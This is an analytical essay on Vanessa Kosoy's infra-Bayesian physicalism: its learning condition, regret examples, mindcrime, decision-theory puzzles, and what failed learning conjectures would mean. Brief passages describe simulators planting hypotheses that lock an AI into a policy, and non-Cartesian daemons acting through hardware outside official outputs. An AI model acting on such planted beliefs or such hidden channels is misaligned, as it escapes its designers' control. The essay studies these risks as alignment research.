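To see what this rules out, suppose the choice about the locked box comes up every morning with a new program, and nothing the agent can observe reveals whether there is a memory cell. Each day, switching the computer off adds 0.3 of regret if there is no memory cell, and leaving it on adds 0.4 if there is one. If the agent switches it off on a fraction f of days, its average regret is 0.3f without the cell and 0.4(1 − f) with it. These are equal at f = 4/7, where both are about 0.17, and any other f makes one of them larger. Making the agent more patient doesn't change this, so the two hypotheses don't form a learnable class. The agent can choose differently every morning,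 so this isn't a trap, but it never gets evidence about which choice is better.

An agent that wants P to run can face the same lack of evidence. Suppose its loss is 0.7 if P doesn't run, but it can run P itself for a loss of 0.3. If a hidden copy is already running, the agent didn't need to incur the 0.3, so it has regret too. But it can safely plan as if there were no hidden copies, because a hidden copy can't increase its loss. The same assumption is dangerous for an agent that objects to P, because a hidden copy would increase that agent's loss.

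So if some worlds contain undetectable runs of a computation that the agent objects to and could have prevented, the agent can't expect a guarantee of near-minimal loss in every world. Kosoy describes this as a limit on the "frequentist guarantees" one can expect, meaning guarantees that hold under each hypothesis separately. Weaker guarantees are still possible. The agent can learn to find and shut down the runs of P that leave detectable traces, and it can do well on average under its prior. If the memory cell has a prior weight of 0.001, leaving the computer on every day gives an average regret of only 0.0004, although the regret is 0.4 in the world where the cell exists.

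Kosoy argues for this claim in a few sentences but doesn't prove it, and she doesn't define "confidently learn". The locked-box calculation supports the claim in one small case, where the class contains two hypotheses that no observation can distinguish. A theorist could avoid such cases by excluding hidden computations from the class, just as learning theorists usually exclude traps. A regret bound for the restricted class might well be provable, but it would guarantee nothing in a world where P was running unobserved.

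## Kosoy's proposal to learn about mathematics instead of physics

Traps and hidden computations can each cause an agent to do badly in some universe without ever having had the evidence to do better. Kosoy accepts that traps make hypotheses about the physical universe impossible to learn in general, so she has given up on general guarantees about it. She proposes that a physicalist agent should instead learn about computable mathematics, meaning what programs output, and keep a fixed prior about physics.

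Mathematics is easier to learn about than physics because an agent can test a claim about a program by running the program as many times as it likes. These tests do nothing irreversible, as long as running programs does no harm that counts against the agent. Under that condition, Kosoy says that an agent with ample computing resources can learn hypotheses about computable mathematics.

Learning about mathematics helps an agent act in the world because a plan's expected loss under a prior is the result of a calculation, usually one far too large to carry out in full. An agent that has learned enough about such calculations will do nearly as well, as judged by its prior, as an ideal Bayesian planner that could finish them all instantly.

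The two-environment trap shows how much this changes the goal. In the trap, action a has a loss of 0 in μ₁ and 1 in μ₂, and action b has the reverse. If the prior gives μ₁ a probability of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b. An agent that works out these two numbers and plays a has learned everything Kosoy now requires, even though it will suffer the maximum loss forever if μ₂ is the real environment.

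Kosoy set out the proposal in an online comment, where she also offers it as a candidate for the ultimate standard of how an agent should behave. The comment's content dates it only roughly. She still calls the theory infra-Bayesian physicalism, so she wrote the comment before renaming it. Her conditions on hypotheses match the non-monotonic version that Ogren wrote up in April 2025, so she had probably worked that version out already. But Ogren listed a suitable definition of regret as future work, so either the comment came later, or they didn't consider the matter settled.

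### Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy divides the agent into three modules. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer for experiments, such as rough simulations of how a plan might turn out. The Learner is the machine learning algorithm, which selects what the Simulator runs and receives the results. The Controller is another general-purpose computer, and the only module connected to the agent's external actions and observations.

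The agent operates in two phases. During Training, which lasts τ steps, the Learner sends commands to the Simulator and writes a program for the Controller, one symbol per step. During Deployment, the Controller runs that program and interacts with the outside world in real time.

The Learner sees nothing of the outside world during Training, but the program it writes can still respond to observations, for example by pulling the left lever after two green lights. Whether such a response is good depends on the prior, and the agent has no separate guarantee that it will discover which physical hypothesis is true.

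A policy, π, gives the probabilities of the Learner's next command and next symbol after each possible training history. These probabilities must be rational so that a program can output them exactly. A metapolicy, μ, specifies one policy for each training length τ. It corresponds to the family of policies in the usual definition of learnability, except that the policies vary with the length of training instead of the agent's patience. Kosoy treats τ as a duration for simplicity, but it could be any measure of the computing resources available for training.

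### The learning condition

In the original theory, Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses described programs and physical states together. The new definition splits the agent's beliefs in two:

- H is a class of hypotheses about mathematics. Each hypothesis Θ in H is an infra-Bayesian belief about the computational universe, y.
- ξ is the prior about the physical universe. For each y, it gives an infra-Bayesian belief about the manifest facts, α.

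Only Θ varies between hypotheses, while ξ is fixed. Together they give a joint belief about (y, α), which must meet the non-monotonic theory's validity conditions. A rough physical prior that at least requires α to contain y has a unique smallest extension that meets these conditions. Some joint beliefs don't split into a mathematical part and a physical part this way, and Kosoy leaves open whether the theory should allow them.

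The definition also needs a rule for supposing that the agent follows a given policy. Kosoy's rule selects a set of "consistent counterpossibles". These are computational universes that fit the policy, and most of them are mathematically impossible, because the Learner's code can really return only one thing. Suppose the agent follows the metapolicy μ at every training length below τ, and the policy π at τ itself. Then y is consistent if it meets two conditions:

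1. At every training length below τ, the Learner's code returns exactly the probabilities that μ prescribes.
2. At every training length up to and including τ, the three modules together respond to any external history with the same action probabilities as they would if the Learner followed μ and π.

So at length τ, the policy constrains only the agent's external behaviour, and the Learner can issue any commands that lead to that behaviour.

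Let C(π) be the set of consistent counterpossibles. The loss ℓ depends on α and possibly on τ, and lies between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original theory, it doesn't have to be monotone. The worst-case expected loss of π at training length τ is

L_τ(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(y, α) · ℓ_τ(α), summing over pairs with y in C(π)

where θ ranges over the joint belief. Let d(π, π′) be the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of training histories, whatever the Simulator might report. The metapolicy μ* satisfies Kosoy's learning condition for Θ if

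Σ min over π of [L_τ(π) + d(π, μ*_τ)] ≤ Σ [min over π of L_τ(π) + e_τ · ε(Θ, N)]

where both sums run over all training lengths below N, and ε goes to zero as N grows.

On the right-hand side, min L_τ(π) is the lowest loss that any policy could achieve at that training length. A policy designed with full knowledge of Θ could write the best Controller program without running any simulations. The left-hand side is the agent's own loss with an allowance for randomness. If we take π to be the agent's own policy, the distance is zero and we get its ordinary loss. But we may instead use the loss of a nearby policy plus its distance from the agent's policy, if that total is smaller.

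The factor e_τ is the upper probability that the agent exists. The definition includes it because regret is automatically small under a hypothesis in which the agent probably doesn't exist. If the agent exists with probability exactly 0.001, multiplying by e_τ tightens a bound of 0.01 to 0.00001, so the agent has to do well in the cases where it exists. Kosoy says the definition would still work without the factor but would be weaker.

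Formally, e_τ is the upper probability that the manifest facts conflict with at least one policy. If no copy of the agent exists, nothing physical depends on what it would do, so the facts are compatible with every policy. Kosoy intends this condition to select universes with at least one copy that followed μ* at all shorter training lengths. But read literally, her formula also includes universes whose manifest facts show that the agent departed from μ* earlier, because those facts conflict with policies too, so the formula may need a small repair.

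The factor also makes the definition depend on the non-monotonic theory, although Kosoy doesn't mention this. The original bridge transform always allows for every program to be running, so the upper probability that the agent exists is always 1 and the factor has no effect.

The last piece is the regret bound, ε(Θ, N). Kosoy expects it to depend on the length of Θ's description and on how much computing power the most informative tests require according to Θ. Suppose Θ implies that a program halts within a million steps and returns 7. The agent can run it for a million steps and check. If Θ implies only that the program returns 7 eventually, the agent could never refute this by waiting, so ε is infinite and the agent doesn't have to learn anything about that program.

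### Each training length on its own

The condition compares policies separately at each training length and takes the agent's behaviour at shorter lengths as given. Kosoy chose this design to prevent traps from reappearing in computational time.

Suppose a company runs the agent many times, giving it slightly more training each time, and in the first run the agent chooses between x and y. Choosing x gives a loss of 0.1 in the first run and 1 in every later run. Choosing y gives a loss of 0.2 in the first run and 0 in every later run.

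| First choice | Loss in first run | Loss in each later run | Regret under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1, in the first run only |

An agent that chooses x has no regret in the first run because 0.1 is the lowest loss available. It has no regret later because nothing it could do by then would reduce its loss. Yet its average loss over a thousand runs is about 1, compared with almost 0 for an agent that chose y. The condition therefore makes learning possible partly by excluding from regret the effects of an early run on later ones.

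### Estimating the loss of a plan

In Kosoy's simplest example of learning, an agent runs random simulations to estimate how well a plan would do under its physical prior. The numbers below come from an independent calculation, not from her results.

A machine contains an archive of a million entries, each recording one simulation as a success or a failure. If the agent picks plan B, the machine draws an entry at random and, if the entry is a failure, shuts down a program that the agent values. Plan A shuts the program down with probability 0.5. A shutdown has a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.5 for plan A and p for plan B, where p is the share of failures in the archive.

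The Learner can't look inside the archive, but it can reproduce any entry on its Simulator. Each hypothesis in H specifies a value of p and leaves open which entries are the failures. (The archive is there because, in the non-monotonic theory, an agent can be certain of a fact about programs only if the physical world reveals that fact.)

The Learner runs n simulations chosen at random, and the Controller picks plan B if fewer than half of them fail. Let g be the gap between p and 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a random sample's average can stray from the true average,

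Pr(the agent picks the worse plan) ≤ exp(−2ng²)

The worse plan has a loss that is g higher, so regret is at most g · exp(−2ng²):

| Failure rate of plan B | Regret, 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00007 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.030 | 0.0003 | Practically 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.0098 | 0.0082 | 0.0014 |

When the failure rate is very close to 0.5, the agent often picks the worse plan, but this hardly matters because the plans are nearly equally good. Regret is at most about 0.31/√n for any p.

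To connect this with the learning condition, say that the Learner runs τ simulations when its training lasts τ steps, and ignore the time it takes to write the Controller's program. Average regret over all training lengths below N is then at most about

0.61/√N + 0.5/N

which is 0.006 for N = 10,000. The agent certainly exists, so e_τ is 1 and this expression can serve as ε. It goes to zero as N grows, so the agent learns every hypothesis in this small class.

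### Why the simulations have to be random

Suppose the failure rate is 0.3, and the Learner runs the simulations in order from entry 1 instead of at random. The hypothesis allows any arrangement of the 300,000 failures, so in the worst case they are all at the start of the archive. Up to n = 600,000, at least half of the simulations it runs fail, so the agent picks plan A, with a regret of 0.2. With random sampling, 100 simulations are enough to bring regret below 0.0001.

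Kosoy describes this problem in terms of Murphy, the imaginary opponent who chooses the worst case a hypothesis allows. If Murphy knows which simulations the agent will run, he can fool the agent by making exactly those behave differently from the rest. He can't do this if the agent picks simulations at random, because a computational universe fixes every program's output before the agent picks.

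An infra-Bayesian agent needs its own source of randomness because its beliefs are sets of distributions. A Bayesian who considered all arrangements of the failures equally likely could run the first hundred simulations and do just as well. But an infra-Bayesian agent has to do well against Murphy, who isn't restricted to likely arrangements.

### Rare mistakes and many copies

Random sampling makes mistakes rare but doesn't eliminate them. In a universe with many copies of the agent, even a very rare mistake will happen somewhere.

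Suppose a million copies face the archive, each with its own random sample of 100 simulations, and the failure rate is again 0.3. The loss is now 1 if even one copy picks plan A, the worse plan, and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least half of a copy's simulations fail is about 0.00002, so about 22 copies will pick plan A on average, and the chance that none does is less than one in a billion. The agent's loss is therefore practically 1, and so is its regret under the ordinary definition.

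The distance in the learning condition is meant for this case. Suppose the hypothesis also specifies which entries are failures. We can then describe a policy that samples in the same way but never draws a misleading sample, meaning one in which at least half of the simulations fail. Every copy that follows this policy picks plan B, so the policy's loss is 0. Its distance from the agent's real policy is the probability of a misleading sample, about 0.00002. The left-hand side of the learning condition is therefore at most about 0.00002, even though the agent's ordinary loss is about 1.

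The allowance is smaller than this example may suggest, because Kosoy's distance takes into account everything the Simulator could report, including reports that Θ rules out. The policy "always pick plan B" is therefore at distance 1 from the agent's policy, because a Simulator that reported only failures would make the agent pick plan A every time.

If the hypothesis gives only the share of failures, we can't use the policy that avoids misleading samples, because the hypothesis doesn't identify them. The agent then has to make mistakes rarer by running more simulations. With 300 simulations, each copy's chance of a mistake is below 4 in 100 billion, so the chance that any of the million copies makes one is below 0.00004. But for any fixed number of simulations, the problem returns if there are enough copies.

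Even where the allowance works, a low-regret theorem of this kind would not always imply a low loss in a universe with many copies. In the example with 22 mistaken copies, the valued program shuts down and the loss is 1, but the regret under the learning condition is 0.00002. Anyone using such a theorem as a safety guarantee would need to check separately how many copies there could be and how much damage one mistaken copy could do.

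### Ignoring side effects

Running a computation can have effects besides producing a result. For example, it uses electricity and warms the hardware. A physicalist agent may also object to the computation itself. If a simulated person suffers, that suffering can add directly to the agent's loss, a problem known as mindcrime. An agent that counted such effects might have to avoid the experiments it needs.

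Kosoy removes these effects from the learning problem through the second condition on consistent counterpossibles. One Learner might write a good Controller program immediately, while another first simulates a million people in pain and then writes exactly the same program. The agent's external behaviour is the same in both cases, so both policies have the same set C(π) and the same loss, and the simulations can't count against the second Learner. The original conjecture's assumption that experiments add little loss therefore holds automatically for anything the agent runs on its Simulator, except that these runs use up training time.

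Kosoy gives two other reasons for constraining only the agent's combined behaviour. One is that the Learner has to be able to rely on the Simulator's results. Somebody could run the Learner's code with a fake Simulator that reports that 7 × 9 is 16. Under the new rule, the policy doesn't constrain what the Learner does then, so the agent doesn't have to plan for it. The fair counterfactual protected the agent from faulty computers in a similar way.

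The other reason is that the agent should be able to trust its Controller. Otherwise, the agent's "actions" and "observations" might have no connection to its real motors and cameras. Kosoy adds that this isn't strictly necessary for learning.

For training lengths below τ, the rule does constrain the Learner's exact behaviour. By then, what the Learner did is information about the past, and Kosoy argues that using it doesn't interfere with learning or with choosing a policy.

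An obvious worry is that the effects the agent ignores could be dangerous. Kosoy mentions non-Cartesian daemons, which are processes inside a computation that could influence the world through the hardware, without going through the agent's official outputs. She makes three points in reply:

- During Training, the algorithm has no outside observations, so nothing inside it is likely to learn how to carry out a cyberattack.
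- During Deployment, any danger would come from the algorithm that the Controller runs, and the agent does take that algorithm into account when it chooses a policy.
- The designers could include self-modification among the agent's actions, so that it could make itself safer. She thinks this would probably require a carefully designed prior.

The point about Training is weaker than it looks. A physical prior good enough for planning will include universes with computers like the agent's own, and the Simulator is meant to explore what happens in such universes. A process inside the Simulator might therefore learn a lot about how computers work without receiving any observations. Kosoy says only that the lack of observations arguably makes an attack unlikely, which seems about right.

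None of Kosoy's three points addresses the moral problem. If simulated suffering matters, it matters during Training too, and an agent designed to meet this condition has no reason to limit that suffering. She defends ignoring it partly because counting it would usually rule out the unlimited experiments that learning requires. She also makes a more general argument about what an agent can fairly be judged on.

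### Fairness and updatelessness

The original theory is updateless, meaning that the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. A strictly updateless agent would consider every consequence of its policy, including the side effects of its thinking and the effects of having particular action probabilities. Kosoy acknowledges that the new definition departs from strict updatelessness in both respects.

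Kosoy's justification comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on timeless decision theory. To the objection that Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, rewards irrational agents, Yudkowsky replied that a decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Kosoy applies the same principle to learning. The side effects of thinking are part of how the agent decides, so she ignores them. She also allows for small differences in probability, since the agent should in some sense be responsible for its decisions and not for the exact probabilities behind them.

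The principle works well for setting aside contrived problems, such as a predictor that punishes anyone who thinks in alphabetical order. It does less to justify ignoring mindcrime, because a simulated person can suffer without anyone setting up an unfair test. The suffering is a consequence of what the agent does, and a physicalist loss function is supposed to measure such consequences.

The new definition also changes what the agent does in a puzzle called logical counterfactual mugging. Omega looks at a digit of π that the agent hasn't calculated. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent to accept an extra loss of 0.1. If it is even, Omega lowers the agent's loss by 0.5, but only if the agent would have agreed to the request. To an agent that considers odd and even equally likely, a policy of agreeing changes the expected loss by

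0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2

so agreeing is worthwhile. Now suppose Omega repeats the game with longer and longer training:

| Digit that Omega uses | Effect of always agreeing, per round | What Kosoy's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The same odd digit every round | Adds 0.1 | Learns the digit and stops agreeing |
| A new digit every round | Lowers the loss by 0.2 on average | Keeps agreeing |

If Omega used the same odd digit every time, a strictly updateless agent would keep agreeing forever, because it would still judge the policy by its original uncertainty. This illustrates a conflict between updatelessness and learning that Abram Demski, another researcher on the foundations of agency, had pointed out. Kosoy thinks her definition arguably resolves the conflict, because the agent learns facts that keep coming up but still behaves updatelessly towards new ones. She hasn't worked out exactly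 when a digit counts as new. She says Omega could even use the same digit for several rounds before changing it.

### The conjecture about functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though its choice determines the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, Omega fills a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave behind a small, certain reward. The agent leaves the small reward because an agent with that policy finds the closed box full.

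Kosoy suspects that, after enough repetitions, agents satisfying her definition would behave as functional decision theory recommends in problems where Omega responds to the agent's action probabilities. She requires Omega's response to be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the agent's probabilities can change Omega's probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.

She doesn't explain the condition, but the allowance for randomness suggests why she needs it. Suppose the agent leaves the small reward with probability 0.999. One version of Omega fills the closed box with the same probability. Another fills it only if the agent is certain to leave the small reward.

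| Omega's rule | How often the box is full | Loss under the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with the agent's own probability | 99.9% of the time | Within 0.001 of the minimum |
| Fill only if the agent's probability is exactly 1 | Never | Within 0.001 of the minimum |

With the strict Omega, the agent finds an empty box every time, but it counts as nearly perfect under the learning condition because a policy at distance 0.001 would always find the box full. The agent would have no incentive to remove its last bit of randomness. The Lipschitz condition excludes this Omega. If Omega's probabilities change by at most K times as much as the agent's, the real losses of two policies at distance d should differ by at most about (K + 1)d in a single round, so a small distance means a small difference in loss.

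This makes the conjecture plausible for single-round problems with a smooth predictor but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't cover the standard version of Newcomb's problem, where some authors have Omega leave the box empty if the agent randomizes at all.

### What Kosoy has proved

Kosoy's comment contains a definition and a set of remarks about it, with no theorems about learning:

| Statement | What kind of statement it is | Status |
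|---|---|---|
| The learning condition | Definition | Stated in full, apart from the assumptions about the Simulator |
| An agent with enough computing power can learn computable mathematics | Assertion | No proof, and no particular class H |
| Learning mathematics leads to approximately Bayesian planning | Assertion | No proof |
| ε depends on the length of Θ and the resources needed to test it | Expectation | No formula |
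| Behaviour converges to functional decision theory | Conjecture | No proof |
| The agent is updateless about new mathematical facts | Claim | No precise criterion |

Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any computation, and that any particular computation that halts will run quickly once τ is large enough. The proposal also needs further assumptions, which she says could concern the Simulator's code, the definition of Γ or the hypotheses in H, but she doesn't state them. A proof would depend on these details, because a hypothesis that gave the wrong output for the Simulator's own code could make every experiment misleading.

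Nobody appears to have proved that any interesting class is learnable under the definition. The archive example suggests that the condition can be met, but it avoids most of the difficulty because it has a single unknown number, two plans, and an obvious set of simulations to run. With a rich class of mathematical hypotheses, the Learner would have to work out which programs are worth running and how long to wait for each one. It would then have to search for a good Controller program among candidates whose number grows exponentially with program length.

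## What failure would mean for the claim to solve naturalized induction

Kosoy and Appel call their work "a formal theory of naturalized induction" in its full title. A solution to naturalized induction needs hypotheses that can describe a world containing the agent, and some assurance that the agent will get from its evidence to good hypotheses. The theory provides the hypotheses, but the assurance depends on the learning conjectures. If those were false, only some of the theory's claimed benefits would remain.

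### Which benefits depend on learning

| Claimed benefit | Where it comes from | Does it need a learning guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| No privileged observer | The form of the hypotheses and a simplicity prior | No |
| Reasoning about one's own origins | The definition of policy loss | Only to find the right theory |
| Resistance to hypotheses planted by simulators | A simplicity prior and a cautious algorithm | Yes |
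| Values that survive a change of physics | A loss defined on computations | Only to act on the values well |

The towel on the camera is the clearest case of a benefit that doesn't need learning. Suppose it is about to rain, and covering the camera would lower the agent's loss by 0.01. Under a rival hypothesis to ordinary physics, the fine-structure constant changes as soon as every pixel is black, which causes a loss of 1. If the rival takes five more bits to describe, a Cartesian agent gives it 1/32 of the weight of ordinary physics. This adds about 0.03 to the expected loss from covering the camera, more than the 0.01 saved, so the agent leaves the camera uncovered.

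Kosoy and Appel estimate that, for a physicalist agent, such an exception adds about as much complexity as the agent's own source code. Even if the code is only 1,000 bits long, the rival hypothesis has a relative weight of 2^−1000, and the agent covers the camera. It gets this right before it has any data about towels, so a regret bound would add little.

The choice of prior matters more. Kosoy and Appel mention measuring description length relative to the agent's source code, which would put physicalism and Cartesian dualism on a roughly equal footing for selfish agents. But hypotheses could then refer to the agent's code without adding to their description length, and the protection against strange beliefs about cameras might disappear.

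Reasoning about origins also follows mostly from the definitions. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining why it exists. Kosoy and Appel's example is evolution, which explains why we exist and also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

For example, suppose evolution and a rival theory have equal prior weight. Under evolution, the agent's code runs with probability 0.9, and if it runs, using antibiotics sparingly lowers the agent's loss by 0.2. Under the rival theory, bacteria never adapt and the code runs with probability 0.01, but if it runs, using antibiotics freely lowers the loss by 0.5. A Cartesian agent compares 0.2 with 0.5 and uses antibiotics freely. A physicalist agent compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and uses antibiotics sparingly.

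On AXRP, Kosoy describes Cartesian agents as "ontologically incapable" of this kind of reasoning. They cannot treat their own existence as evidence, but they can still use experiments to learn that bacteria adapt. A physicalist agent needs experiments too, because if all its theories of biology are bad, it will favour whichever one makes the agent's existence likely, and only further evidence can correct that.

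### Simulators and changes of physics

Resistance to simulators depends much more on learning. Without bridge rules, the simulators in Kosoy's attack lose most of their advantage, but physicalism doesn't rule out the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel suggest that "consensus" algorithms could provide the remaining protection. They don't specify one, but in general an agent using such an algorithm acts only when all sufficiently likely hypotheses agree that it should.

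If the false hypothesis has four times the weight of the true one, the agent only has to consider hypotheses with at least a quarter of the leading weight. If the ratio is 2^100, it has to consider hypotheses down to 2^−100 of the leading weight, and there are so many of these that some will almost always give it a reason to hesitate. Even when the ratio is four, someone would have to prove that the agent stops hesitating after a reasonable time, and this would be a learning guarantee.

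In one version of the attack that Filan describes, the simulators predict that something terrible will happen if the AI ever departs from a particular policy. An AI that believes them never departs from it, so it never sees evidence that the prediction is false.

Kosoy hopes for a more general defence based on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two Bayesians who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Two Cartesian agents in the same universe don't really share a prior, since each describes the world from its own point of view. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents with similar priors would converge on compatible beliefs if each could see what the other sees. An AI would then accept a simulation hypothesis only if its user ought to accept it too.

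This conjecture is a claim about learning, because it concerns what agents come to believe after seeing evidence. Kosoy also isn't sure whether the two agents would need similar utility functions. If they do, the argument could become circular for an AI that is still learning what its user wants.

Whether values survive a change of physical theory is a separate question. A loss defined on computations keeps its meaning under any physics, but the agent has to work out which computations run under the new physics. Suppose the agent wants diamonds and defines them with a classical model of physics. Kosoy and Appel note that the computations the bridge transform finds in another physical theory may or may not include the ones that define diamonds. If they don't, the agent could be surrounded by diamonds and believe there are none. A regret bound wouldn't reveal this mistake, because regret is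 calculated with the same loss function and the same bridge transform.

### Four ways the conjectures could fail

Theorists might never find a usable definition of regret for physicalist agents. A usable definition must not count an agent as successful merely because it probably doesn't exist, or because one of its many copies got lucky. Some agent must also be able to satisfy it. Kosoy's definition in terms of learning mathematics is the current candidate, and it may have a flaw that nobody can repair.

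In that case, no precise conjectures would be left to prove. A physicalist agent could still rank policies by their policy loss, but nobody could check the ranking independently. That would remove the check that Kosoy and Appel hoped would support the fair counterfactual. It would also rule out Ogren's suggestion that regret bounds could rigorously define what makes an algorithm an agent.

A definition of learnability might work but apply only to trivial classes of hypotheses. Some classes of translated Cartesian hypotheses are learnable, but they describe only an agent whose code runs once, through a complete life. If theorists couldn't get much further, an agent that someone might copy, simulate or switch off would have well-defined beliefs, but they would have no assurance that it would ever improve them. The theory would then represent an agent's place in the world but explain little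 about induction.

The third possibility is that physicalist agents learn, but no faster than Cartesian ones. This would refute the claim that they learn faster because they need no bridge rules. It might also weaken the defence against simulators, depending on why the speeds are equal. Suppose the laws of physics take 300 bits to describe and a bridge rule takes 500. If a physicalist agent needs 500 bits to describe how programs and physics are entangled, both kinds of agent must learn an 800-bit hypothesis. The defence would then be weaker, because attackers could choose a universe where the entanglement has a short description. But if physicalist hypotheses are shorter, and the bounds are equal only because something else dominates both, such as the loss from running experiments, the defence is unaffected.

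Kosoy argues on AXRP that physicalism would remain important even if designers didn't have to build it into their agents. Anyone who analysed a Cartesian agent without considering that it might discover physicalism could be badly wrong about which hypothesis it would come to believe. This argument doesn't require physicalist agents to learn faster.

Finally, regret bounds might hold only for monotone losses. They would then cover an agent that wants diamonds or gliders, but not one that objects to torture. Giving the second agent the nearest monotone loss wouldn't solve this. In the example of the agent that hates red rooms, pressing the button has no regret under the monotone loss, although it raises the loss that the designer intended.

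Kosoy has called physicalism her best guess about what all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge to. If only monotone agents could learn, a defender of the original theory could take this as some evidence that such minds are monotone and that human preferences are a poor guide to what they are like. This would still be bad news for anyone who wanted an advanced AI to share human preferences.

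### The case that failure would be fatal

In Kosoy's research programme, regret bounds are the main evidence that an agent is rational. Kosoy writes that her thesis on bandits helps in "solidifying our confidence" that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach. The bounds in the thesis cover only Cartesian agents, so they don't provide comparable support for physicalism.

In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have a Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is an agent's average regret over the environments in a prior. If no physicalist agent could meet this general standard, Kosoy would have to conclude that none of them was a reasonable learner.

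The standard is less strict than it sounds, though. Kosoy thinks deep reinforcement learning algorithms already meet it, even though nobody can yet describe the right prior for them or say how fast their regret shrinks. A defender of physicalism could likewise hope there is a suitable prior that theorists haven't found yet.

The case for requiring a regret bound is stronger when it comes to safety. Suppose an AI has the same loss function as its user, and its regret is at most 0.01. If the true world fits the AI's hypothesis, the user's expected loss is at most 0.01 above the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy could achieve. Without a regret bound, we know only what the AI is trying to do, and it might do it very badly. Ogren therefore calls regret bounds "a critical ingredient" in proving that an agent is safe and aligned.

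Failure would also remove much of the justification for the theory's definitions. Kosoy and Appel defend the fair counterfactual and the refinement properties that lead to the monotonicity principle partly on the grounds that learning needs them. If physicalist agents couldn't learn, there would be much less reason to put up with that principle.

### How AIXI manages without such guarantees

The best argument that physicalism could survive is that theorists still study AIXI even though it has no general guarantee of low regret. Hutter did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, so the result doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts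 at random.

A simplified argument shows why, for policies that don't randomize. If a rival does better than policy π in some environment, the two policies must choose differently after some history. We can then construct an environment that leads both to that history, after which π's choice earns the maximum reward forever and any other choice earns nothing. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment. Since the environments in Leike and Hutter's proof need only finitely many states, considering only simpler environments doesn't avoid the problem.

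Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a more worrying result about the "dogmatic prior". For any computable deterministic policy π, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π unless it expects π to bring very little reward. The construction gives each environment a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward once the agent has departed from π. The prior gives the twins far more weight than the originals.

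Suppose the twins have 99% of the weight, and total reward is at most 1. AIXI can then expect a reward of at most 0.01 from departing from π, so it follows π as long as it expects more than that from following it. While it does, each environment and its twin predict the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the twins. Filan's simulators use the same kind of threat.

A physicalist agent has similar guarantees and some of the same weaknesses:

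| Guarantee | AIXI | Physicalist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best average result under its own prior | By definition | By definition, using the worst case within each hypothesis |
| Pareto optimality | Yes, but every policy has it | Yes |
| Accurate predictions about the results of its own actions | Yes, if the true environment is in the prior | Nobody has proved this |
| Low regret in every environment | No, because of traps | No, because of traps |

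The entry for physicalist Pareto optimality is an independent inference. Policy loss is a weighted sum of the losses under the hypotheses. If another policy did at least as well under all of them and better under one with positive weight, its policy loss would be lower, so the agent would have chosen it.

A bad enough prior could determine a physicalist agent's behavior too. For example, a designer could give each hypothesis a twin in which no computation the agent values runs if the agent departs from the policy π. A natural simplicity prior might give these twins little weight, but nobody has fully defined such a prior for physicalist hypotheses.

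AIXI suggests that a theory without regret bounds can still be useful as a definition of ideal behaviour for a given prior. A later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls Hutter's work on AI safety in the AIXI setting underrated. But AIXI has a definite prior and a guarantee about its predictions, and physicalism would be a less useful benchmark if it never acquired either.

Theorists also disagree about whether an agent needs guarantees across a broad class of environments. Some think a good fixed prior is enough, and that evolution selected ours from many. Others think that a theory of intelligence has to explain why an agent does well in our world, and that it can't do this if the agent's success depends on happening to have the right prior.

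### What would survive

Kosoy and Appel's theorems about the bridge transform don't depend on any learning conjecture, and neither does the rule for choosing a policy. The theory was meant mainly to solve the problem of the privileged observer, but it also addresses unobserved rewards, anthropic reasoning and several other problems. Ogren thinks an arbitrary solution to the first problem would be unlikely to do this, and also takes this as evidence that the theory has found some "deeper truth" about agents. The evidence is only moderate, since many of these benefits come from the same decision to describe the world without reference to an observer.

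The intelligence score g, which measures how few random policies do as well as the agent's, would also survive. Kosoy wants to use it to infer what an agent values from what the agent does. A candidate utility function U gets a weight proportional to

2^(g − K(U))

where K(U) is the length of its shortest description in bits. A good candidate is therefore simple, and the agent is unusually good at maximizing it.

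This method has problems unrelated to learning. Suppose a person makes 20,000 yes-or-no choices, and their brain takes 10,000 bits to describe. One candidate utility function assigns 1 to acting exactly as that brain would and 0 to anything else. If the random policies come from a uniform distribution, only one in 2^20,000 does as well as the person, so this candidate's score is 2^10,000. A more sensible candidate might take 1,000 bits to describe, with one in 2^6,000 random policies doing as well as the person. Its score is only 2^5,000, so the method selects the first candidate, which implies that the person's sole aim is to act like themselves.

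Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, which should help. Such a prior would give the policy of copying the brain a probability of about 2^−10,000, so the first candidate's score would drop to around 1. But the sensible candidate's score would change too, and nobody has proved that the method then finds the right values.

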